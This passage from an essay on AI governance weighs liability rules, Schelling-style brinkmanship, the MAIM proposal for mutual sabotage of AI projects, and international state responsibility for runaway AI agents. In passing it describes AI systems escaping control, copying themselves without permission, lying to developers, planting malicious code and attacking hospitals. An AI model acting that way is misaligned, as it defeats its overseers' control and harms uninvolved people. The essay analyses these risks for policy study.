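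Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability on injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause, because proper care frees them from liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* later reversed this ranking for care that costs money. AI safety work requires heavy spending on salaries and computing time, so the later result probably fits it better, though under either rule a developer can pay no more than it has.

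Lawmakers can try to get around this by requiring minimum assets, making a parent company liable for a subsidiary it controls, threatening managers with prison, or requiring insurance. But in Shavell's model, compulsory full coverage removes the financial reason to take any care unless insurers can observe how careful their clients are and charge careless ones more. OpenAI's staff misjudged the warning signs in June, so an insurer would probably have struggled to assess them.

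### Can penalties help if the harm is irreversible?

Shavell also considered regulating safety directly, which is what many advocates of red lines want. Penalties can still influence how developers prepare, provided the developers expect to be around and able to pay. The claim in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* that penalties cannot deter an irreversible loss of control is more convincing when the developer would already lose everything in the disaster, or when nobody would be left in a position to punish it.

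*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability after harm occurs and rules set beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether offenders could pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For loss of control, developers usually know more about their systems than governments do, which favors liability because it leaves them to find the best precautions themselves. The chance that they could not pay, or that nobody would trace the harm to them, favors rules.

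Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining regulation with liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators misjudge risks, and liability is too weak when offenders can escape it.

A government can also penalize breaking a safety rule rather than causing a disaster. It could fine a company for running a dangerous test without monitoring, even if nothing went wrong, while the company could still pay. The company chooses whether to run such a test, so the threat of a fine can influence its decision. Nuclear regulation, which the advocates take as their model, works partly this way, since a regulator can fine an operator or suspend its license without waiting for a meltdown. Such fines make the advocates' rules enforceable. They may also give a developer less reason to hide an accident than a heavy penalty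 for the accident itself would.

Penalties for carelessness will not help much if developers do not know how to make a system safe. The advocates' essay concedes that for many systems based on large language models, developers probably cannot show that the system will stay within a red line. Extra spending on care would then hardly lower the chance of a crossing, so the choice that matters is whether to build or run the system at all. Strict liability affects that choice, within the limits of what the developer can pay, and so does a rule that forbids deployment until the developer has shown that the system will stay within the line.

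### Using a shared danger as a threat

We have so far assumed that states want to reduce the risk, even if they do too little about it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained why a state might deliberately keep a risk alive. A nuclear power cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy both sides, but it can credibly create a situation in which such a war might start by accident, and maintain that situation until the other side gives way. Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance", because the final decision is not wholly in the threatener's hands. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion will not believe him, but may well pick up the oars if the man starts rocking the boat.

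An AI project could serve the same purpose. No government could credibly threaten to release an uncontrollable system on the whole world, including its own citizens. But a government could press on with a fast, badly contained project and tell its rival that it would slow down only in return for concessions. The government would then have a reason to take less care that the care model leaves out. It might also create such a threat unintentionally. Schelling observed that the danger can be a by-product of steps a country takes for other reasons, and a race for economic or military advantage could have that effect.

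The tactic has weaknesses when it relies on AI. The rival has to believe in the danger, and a government that considers loss of control a remote possibility will not concede much to avoid it. The danger must also end if the rival gives way, and it would not if the system had already escaped. Schelling also wanted the period of risk to be short. At 1 percent a week, a figure he uses as an example, the chance of disaster over a year is about 41 percent, and competition in AI has already lasted for years. A year without disaster would not prove that the risk was small. Schelling compares that inference to deciding that Russian roulette is safe after surviving one round.

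In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott question how much Schelling's argument leaves to chance, objecting that it neglects the people who must still decide. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, controlled neither event, but each could choose how to respond. In Pauly and McDermott's view, an accident leads to nuclear war only if a leader then decides to use the weapons, perhaps out of anger or fear.

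An AI system beyond human control might do damage without anyone deciding that it should. Schelling imagined the ideal device for a threat that leaves something to chance as a small black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel would spin once a day and start a total war if the wrong number came up, and its owner could not stop it. Nuclear powers have mostly kept a human decision between an accident and war, but that may not be possible with an AI system that nobody could shut down.

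## Can rivals deter the risky project instead of the accident?

Somebody has to build an AI system before anyone can lose control of it, and a government can usually forbid building it. One way to save deterrence is therefore to move the red line from the system's behavior to the project that a state permits. The state may fear an accident as much as anyone, but it still chooses whether the project goes ahead, and rivals can threaten it over that choice.

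The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

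### How the threat would work

A state that built a superintelligence might control it and invent weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces, or it might lose control and bring disaster on everybody. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes the paper's conclusion that in either case other states' "survival is threatened". Those states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would hold back.

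Unlike a government imposing a penalty after an accident, a government that sabotages a risky project does not need to know whether its rival is ambitious, careless or unlucky, because it is acting to protect itself. Its threat is also easier to believe than a threat to punish a rival that the accident has harmed too, because sabotage may still prevent the damage. The prospect of a shared catastrophe therefore gives rivals a stronger motive for sabotage, even though it weakens the case for penalties.

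The proposed line is the point at which AI systems take over AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defines this "intelligence recursion" as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI only assists people. AI systems would design their own successors with very little human oversight. Within months, a small national lead could grow into an overwhelming one, and the people in charge could lose control.

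The sabotage would come in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A rival might begin by covertly spoiling training runs, move to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centers, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the other side a chance to back down. MIRI points out that they also let the saboteur see whether milder measures work before trying harsher ones.

MAIM is preventive. A state disrupts a rival's AI project as soon as the danger looks imminent, whereas under MAD each side tolerates the other's nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate if they are used. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Most of the ladder is therefore deterrence by denial, and only the top steps, which hit targets outside AI, amount to punishment.

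### Would rivals see the line in time?

MIRI, whose critique of MAIM sets out seven conditions for deterrence, thinks a red line at fully automated AI research fails because that is about as late as anyone could react. Some forecasters find it plausible that a cycle of AI systems building better AI systems would finish before a rival had identified it. The same systems that write ordinary software one week could be designing their successors the next. A government could also use what strategists call salami slicing, automating a little more of the research each month so that no single step ever justified an attack.

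A line drawn earlier is hard to monitor because developers do not train separate models for dangerous research. A model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too, and its makers cannot predict by how much, or how far users will extend its abilities after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to enforce a line if it needs those inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed it.

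Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly which actions by one of its jets would lead a NATO country to shoot it down, but it is probably less aggressive than it would be if it knew that no one would shoot.

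Ambiguity can restrain a leader who is deciding how far to go, but it does less to restrain a company whose researchers hand over one more task to AI every month and never face a decision that feels like crossing a line. The two sides disagree less on this than they seem to. MIRI would prefer to draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line at recursion may come too late, and say that in that case inspections could support earlier lines.

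### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list what made nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to make devastating retaliation almost certain. Everyone understands all this beforehand. The weapons also stay where their owners put them. They argue that MAIM clearly lacks several of these features and may lack the rest. Saboteurs might destroy a data center and find that training had moved elsewhere, or that the victim had built a second site underground.

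Hendrycks and Khoja object that this holds MAIM to the standards of a retaliatory system. A state that stops a project in advance does not need forces that can survive a first strike. Nor does anyone need to identify the saboteur, since the prospect of sabotage from any source can discourage a project. This answers part of the criticism but leaves open whether a rival would recognize the danger and whether its attack would work.

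MIRI doubts that sabotage would work. After an attack on a model's training, developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines within its reach. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja point instead to how vulnerable the targets were in 2025. Frontier data centers were too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories had lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also expect MAIM only to hold off the most destabilizing projects for some years while states arrange something more dependable.

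The victim might also strike back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter China from attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if that threat protects the power grid, it may also protect data centers, and then the country with the strongest nuclear threat could build whatever AI it wanted.

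The two sides also disagree about politics. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect these attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes.

### Why not carry on regardless?

The main critique from RAND, an American research organization that has advised the government on nuclear strategy since the 1940s, is Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They feared that neither side would know when the critical moment had come, so each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might attack on a false alarm. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr added that neither country could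 hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

They also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its program, and a state that ignores the threat loses, at worst, roughly the same thing. It might as well carry on. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how far this objection reaches. Suppose that success is worth V to the state, that the project costs K, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. Carrying on is then worth:

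(1 − s)·V − K

If stopping is worth nothing, V is 100 and K is 10, the state should carry on unless sabotage succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. If V is 1,000 because the prize is lasting dominance, the threshold rises to 99 percent. Hardly any saboteur could guarantee that success rate, so the RAND objection holds on these assumptions.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals attach it to a recursion in particular, the state has a reason to choose a less dangerous method. In terms of the calculation, the alternative is no longer worth nothing. If slower research under human direction is worth 50, sabotage has to succeed only 40 percent of the time before the slower path is the better choice. This works only if rivals leave the slower project alone, which is a good reason to threaten one specific activity and not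 "superintelligence" in general. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. (Protection cuts both ways here, because it raises the cost but makes sabotage less likely to succeed.)

MAIM's defenders respond to the charge that it invites war by arguing that the danger comes from the race. States with poor information and a great deal to fear might attack each other with or without a doctrine, and escalation ladders, dialogue and inspections would at least make this less likely. This answer is fair but incomplete, because officials who have publicly promised to sabotage a recursion are under pressure to act on ambiguous intelligence when they could otherwise wait.

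In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are sympathetic to deterrence as an alternative to a race for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the best humans at every mental task), but they think it carries escalation risks. If developers improve their security until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer work, missiles would be the only option left. A government might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. Deterrence also works only on leaders who already believe in it, and some may not. It would probably be temporary, since better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centers.

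Their last worry is that states locked in mutual sabotage would want AI systems that are good at prevailing over a powerful enemy, and might train them to seek power. A regime meant to prevent loss of control could thus encourage one of the behaviors that the Beijing scientists wanted to ban. But if the regime slowed the race, there would be more time to learn how to make AI systems safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to know which effect is larger, or whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to end in nuclear war.

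Delaney, who had helped write one of the critiques, later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence, 60 percent that China would then delay the American effort by at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate how MAIM depends on a sequence of uncertain steps.

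### Is the line still ahead?

When Hendrycks and his co-authors chose their line in 2025, AI could assist researchers but was clearly not replacing them. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research. METR later studied the question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may already be visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to building AI.

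By Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, no one has crossed the line yet, because people still direct this research. It is harder to say how close developers are to crossing it. Faster coding does not speed up research in proportion. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, even instant code can at most double the pace, unless the researcher changes how the work is done. Kwa, who modeled this effect using figures that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026, warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A company that kept a few people to approve experiments that AI systems had designed, run and interpreted would also arguably never reach "full" automation.

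This looks much like the salami slicing that MIRI predicted, although it could have happened without anyone planning it. Monitoring looks difficult too. Anthropic's risk report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected that the results were little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. A foreign government would have even less information for judging the risk.

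Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted the doctrine. Mazarr found in early 2026 that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues describe President Trump as determined to win the race, although his administration has allowed some advanced chips to go to China. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity", but think this might change if a recursion were visibly under way.

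In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND strategists Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient so that attacking it would be less tempting. MAIM depends on keeping AI projects vulnerable to attack, so a government cannot fully pursue both strategies. Resilience would make a false alarm less dangerous but would also leave other countries less able to stop a project that was going wrong.

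### What a line around projects leaves out

If the red line is drawn at the risky project instead of the accident, rivals can direct their threat at the government that permits the project. In the United States, private companies make many of the decisions, so the threat works only if the government is able and willing to restrain them. MIRI suggests that a government might let them continue because it fears falling behind.

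The new line also covers different events. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved no automated AI research, so the ban would not have applied. It would also not apply to a commercial system that copied itself to a stranger's computer or lied to its developers. MAIM targets the conditions in which its authors think the worst of these behaviors would become uncontrollable, rather than the behaviors themselves.

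Conversely, an automated research project could be well contained, commit none of the forbidden acts and still provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this because even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would let those owners dominate everyone else. But spending heavily on safety would then not protect a developer from attack, so developers would have one less reason to do it. Rivals could spare the safer projects only if they could inspect them and agree on what counts as safe.

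## When is a state responsible for a crossing it did not order?

If an AI agent from one country disables a bank or a hospital in another, the victims may sue the developer, and their government may have a claim against the developer's government. International law's general rules for claims between states do not require that anyone ordered the damage. A state can be responsible because people acting on its behalf ran the system, or because it failed to restrain others who did.

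The standard account of these rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's legal experts to develop and codify international law. Courts regularly rely on the 59 Articles, although they are not a treaty and the General Assembly only commended them to governments. The textbook chapter *State Responsibility* describes them as a reliable restatement of customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

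### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's obligations. Conduct includes omissions, and governments have based at least as many claims on omissions as on acts.

The International Law Commission's Articles set out only the rules for deciding when a state has breached an obligation and what follows from the breach. The obligations themselves come from treaties and custom, so the Articles contain nothing about hacking or self-replication. A state is legally responsible for crossing a red line only if some rule bound it at the time. By December 2026 governments had agreed no treaty banning the behaviors in the Beijing statement, so a victim has to rely on older and more general duties.

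Whether a breach requires fault or harm also depends on the obligation. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so no state can commit it by accident. A state that has promised to pass a law breaks its promise by not passing it, even if nobody suffers. The Commission wrote that if an obligation doesn't mention a state of mind, it is "only the act of a State that matters". Governments could therefore write a treaty that made a state responsible for an unapproved copy of an AI system, even if nobody had wanted the copy.

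### Whose conduct counts as the state's?

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies, courts and town councils. Whatever they do in their official capacity is the state's act, and under Article 7 this remains true when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In one case that the International Law Commission cites, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them.

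Article 5 extends the rule to outsiders whom the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as private guards in a prison, but only when they are using that authority. If a railway company has police powers, the state is responsible for how it polices the trains but not for how it sells tickets.

Article 8 applies to private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the 1980s the United States financed and supplied the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did. To attribute their abuses to Washington, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

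This test would often let a state avoid responsibility for a runaway AI system. According to the International Law Commission, a state that directs an operation is not responsible for conduct that was only incidental to it and "which escaped from the State's direction or control". A state also generally does not take on the risk that private people will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. The less control anyone has over the system, the harder it is to attribute the damage to the state under Article 8.

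Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. The militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for Iran, but the ICJ treated the occupation as Iran's own act from the time Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and other Iranian authorities had decided to continue it. Approval alone is not usually enough, since the state has to make the conduct its own. A government that found a runaway agent inside a foreign network and kept using the access for spying would probably have done so. A government can also accept responsibility for something it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, which would give it an honorable way to settle a claim over an accident.

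None of these rules treats a machine as the actor. In the Commission's account, a state can act only through people, so some person or group must have done something or failed to do it. In law, an AI agent that ignores its instructions is closer to a piece of equipment than to a disobedient official. Lawyers have to find the people who built it, launched it or left it running, and then establish whether those people were acting for the state.

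### The duty to take care

A state may have broken a duty of its own even if nobody involved was acting for it. This duty, called due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable measures against serious harm to others arising from its territory. Courts have developed it mostly in cases about mines, smoke and rivers.

In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States complained that fumes from a smelter in British Columbia were damaging crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter, and it set detailed controls on the emissions. Lawyers still disagree about whether Canada's duty was to be careful or to prevent the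 damage outright.

The Corfu Channel case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines. It nevertheless held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania must have known about them and gave the ships no warning. A state, the judges said, must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. They refused to presume that Albania knew everything that happened in its waters, but allowed Britain to prove knowledge by circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the place where direct evidence might be found. (Britain won damages of about £844,000. Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.)

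In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina objected to two mills that Uruguay had authorized on the river between them. The ICJ explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor public and private operators. If a project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must have its environmental effects assessed beforehand. The court found that Uruguay had breached a treaty between the two countries by failing to inform Argentina in time, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. A state can therefore break a duty of precaution without causing any damage.

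The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change applied similar reasoning to a danger with millions of private sources. The judges called the standard of due diligence stringent because the threat is so serious. A state may act wrongfully by failing to regulate companies that emit greenhouse gases. The wrongful act is then the state's own failure, not the emissions, so nobody has to attribute the companies' conduct to the state. The opinion is not binding, but it is the fullest recent statement of how the duty works for a danger created mainly by private companies.

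A lawyer would have to argue by analogy in a case about AI. The Corfu Channel rule applies beyond the environment, but governments disagree over how far it binds them in cyberspace. Reasonable care is also hard to define where engineers have not agreed on which precautions work.

### A duty to try and a duty to succeed

Due diligence usually requires a state to try to prevent something, not to guarantee that it won't happen. Suppose that one treaty obliges states to take all reasonable measures to stop AI systems copying themselves without permission, and another obliges them to ensure that it never happens. If a state takes all reasonable measures and its system still copies itself without permission, the state has complied with the first treaty and broken the second. Duties to prevent something are usually of the first kind. The International Law Commission says they require all reasonable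 or necessary measures "without warranting that the event will not occur".

Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens, so even a careless state is not in breach until then, unless it also had a duty to take some specific precaution, as Uruguay did.

The two kinds of duty roughly correspond to negligence and strict liability. Shavell's comparison of those rules also applies to states, so only a duty to succeed gives a careful state a reason to permit fewer dangerous projects. But governments are less likely to accept a duty to succeed at something they cannot fully control.

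### The stricter rule for space

Governments did accept such a rule for spacecraft. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires them to authorize and continually supervise the companies. No one has to prove that a company was acting on the state's instructions. The Liability Convention of 1972 added that a state that launches an object must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault, though for collisions in space the victim has to prove fault. A state also counts as a launching state if it procures the launch or provides the territory or facility for it.

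The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to Canada's statement of claim, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally. The Soviet ambassador said that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. The accident was therefore a failure of a safety measure, which was no defense under the Convention.

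Canada searched for the debris and cleaned it up in two phases. The figures below are in Canadian dollars.

| | Total cost | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| **January to April 1978** | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| **April to October 1978** | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| **Both phases** | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

Canada claimed only its extra costs, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest, according to *After the Fall*, a legal analysis of the dispute. It presented the claim in early 1979. Negotiations began almost a year later, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million dollars, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost. The Soviet Union did not expressly acknowledge any legal liability in the settlement.

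Canada had also argued more broadly that absolute liability for high-risk activities had become a general principle of international law. If that were right, a state might already have to pay for harm caused by a dangerous AI system without any new treaty. But the Soviet Union never conceded the point, so the settlement is weak evidence for it.

Satellites are also easier to fit into such a rule than AI systems. Few states launch them, launches are easy to see, and the people below can do little to protect themselves. Canada could also show where the wreckage came from, since the Soviet Union admitted the satellite was its own and one fragment had Cyrillic lettering. An AI model may be built by a laboratory in one country and run on rented computers in a second for a customer in a third. A treaty on the same lines would have to specify which of these countries counts as the launching state,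 or make them share the compensation.

### One hospital and four developers

Suppose an AI system from State A breaks into a hospital's network in State B and shuts it down, though nobody ordered or wanted this. Whether State A is likely to be responsible depends on who developed and ran the system.

If the laboratory that built and ran the system is part of State A's government, State A is probably responsible, because the laboratory's decisions are the state's decisions. It is no defense that the staff broke their own safety rules. State B must still identify a rule that State A breached. Its better argument is that State A's own laboratory violated its sovereignty by disabling a hospital on its territory, although some governments, notably Britain's, doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. If that argument fails, State B would have to show that the laboratory was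 careless. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs fits poorly because it concerns coercion, which is hard to find in an accident.

Britain came fairly close to this situation in July 2026, during the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. If the software maintainer had accepted the agent's malicious code and that code had disabled a foreign hospital, Britain could not have blamed a private company, because the Institute is part of the government.

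If the company was a **state contractor**, State A's responsibility depends on what the contract was for. If State A's law gave the company governmental powers, such as the power to police networks and disable hostile servers, State A is responsible for the company's conduct under Article 5, even when the company breaks its instructions. If the company was merely developing a model for the government, Article 8 applies, and the attack probably can't be attributed to State A because it escaped the state's control. Owning the company would not by itself change this, because international law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. But State A knew about the project and could have supervised it, so State B might well succeed in claiming that State A failed to take care.

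**A private firm the state knew nothing about.** State A is probably not responsible. The firm was not acting for the state, and a government cannot take reasonable measures against a danger it has no reason to suspect. State B's best reply would be that State A should have known, because due diligence includes some vigilance. This reply has been stronger since the summer of 2026, when several organizations published accounts of such incidents. But knowing that AI agents sometimes attack strangers is far from knowing that a particular firm is about to lose control of one.

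When a private firm's system escapes after State A was warned about the firm, State A is probably responsible if it could have done something reasonable and did not. It might have inspected the firm, ordered a pause or at least alerted State B. If it did those things promptly and the system escaped anyway, it has probably met its duty. State A cannot excuse its inaction by pointing out that its own law gave it no power over the firm, since a state may not rely on its internal law to avoid an international obligation.

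Even if State B proved that State A was responsible, it might not receive any compensation. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have prevented the genocide. State B could face the same difficulty if State A argued that an inspection would have found nothing wrong. The hospital's own carelessness might also reduce the award, because Article 39 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* requires reparation to take account of negligence on the victim's side.

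The difference between the two private firms gives governments an incentive to avoid warnings, because a warning creates a duty to act. The incident reports that leaders asked for in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* would warn states about many firms that would otherwise be unknown to them. That would help victims, but it may make governments less eager to collect the reports. A rule like the Liability Convention would remove the incentive, because State A would have to pay in all four versions.

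### Could State A plead that it lost control?

In a few circumstances, the Articles excuse what would otherwise be a breach. The obvious one for a runaway AI system is force majeure (Article 23), an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. The usual example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. A state cannot invoke force majeure merely because compliance has become harder or more expensive, or if it brought about the situation itself.

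The International Law Commission also excluded situations that arise from a state's neglect, even if the injury was accidental. It cited a 1906 incident in which a bullet from a French warship's rifle practice fatally wounded an American naval officer entering the Chinese harbor of Chefoo. France paid after the United States argued that proper precautions would have prevented the accident.

The plea would therefore rarely help State A. If its duty was to take care, it either did so and needs no excuse, or was careless and cannot rely on the plea. Force majeure matters more when a state has a duty to succeed, but a state that promises an outcome may have accepted the risk of failure, in which case Article 23 does not protect it either. It is also harder to call an escape unforeseen when developers have published reports of earlier ones.

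### May State B disable the system itself?

Suppose the system is still attacking the hospital from a data center in State A. State B wants to stop it by breaking into the data center's computers, which would ordinarily violate State A's rights.

If State A is responsible for a wrongful act that injures State B, State B can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make State A stop and repair the damage. They must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and free of any threat or use of force. State B must normally call on State A to comply and offer to negotiate first, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. If State A had done nothing wrong, State B is itself responsible for a wrongful act.

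Countermeasures may not serve as punishment. The International Law Commission wrote that they are meant to induce the other state to comply and must end once it does. State A would have to end the attack and make full reparation to State B, but it would owe no penalty. The law of state responsibility therefore provides little basis for deterrence by punishment, although having to pay full compensation may still make a government more careful.

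If State A has broken no rule, as is likely with the unknown firm, State B cannot take countermeasures. It can still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as withdrawing voluntary aid. State B would have to plead necessity (Article 25) to enter the data center's computers, a plea that does not depend on wrongdoing by State A. The intrusion must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of State A or of the international community. State B must not have contributed substantially to the danger.

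In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. When other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no government protested. The International Law Commission treats this as an example of necessity. The ICJ accepted necessity as a plea in principle in 1997, but states that invoke it seldom succeed.

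State B may sometimes disable the system even though State A has broken no rule, but only in an emergency. It would have a reasonable case if patients were in danger, State A could not or would not act in time, and a limited intrusion would stop the attack. Its case would be weak if the hospital could disconnect from the internet, because necessity does not apply when another lawful method would work, even an expensive or inconvenient one. State B would also have to avoid shutting down other important services in the same data center, and it might owe compensation for any damage.

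The same rules make MAIM, the proposal that states sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, difficult to justify in law. A state that permits automated AI research has not broken any existing treaty, so its rivals cannot justify sabotage as a countermeasure. A plea of necessity requires clear evidence of the peril. The ICJ has accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable, and few people would say that loss of control is either. The plea also does not excuse bombing a data center, because these rules never excuse aggression. A state that wanted to use force would need the Security Council's authorization or a valid claim of self-defense.

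### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that general international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Their argument rests partly on the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when the harm may be irreversible. They regard this as a general principle of international law that now covers threats to human existence. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. They conclude that states must regulate AI development even though experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe.

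If Druzin and colleagues are right, a state could be in breach simply because it lacked adequate regulation, even before any harm occurred, such as a hospital failing. The duty would also apply even if the state did not know about a particular firm. But each step of this argument is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. The United States has long described precaution as an approach, not a rule of law, and the ICJ has used it to inform other duties without declaring it an obligation in its own right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the principle because regulation carries risks too, so a rule against every uncertain risk would forbid both acting and not acting.

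A state owes human rights duties mainly to people within its jurisdiction, and governments disagree about how far those duties extend to people abroad. This limit matters less for extinction, which would also kill the state's own population, than for harm to a hospital in another country. Even if the duty exists, it does not specify what regulation would be adequate. The argument from due diligence is more modest and rests on firmer precedents. Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable measures against a foreseeable danger of serious harm abroad, but leaves open whether that means licensing, inspections or a ban.

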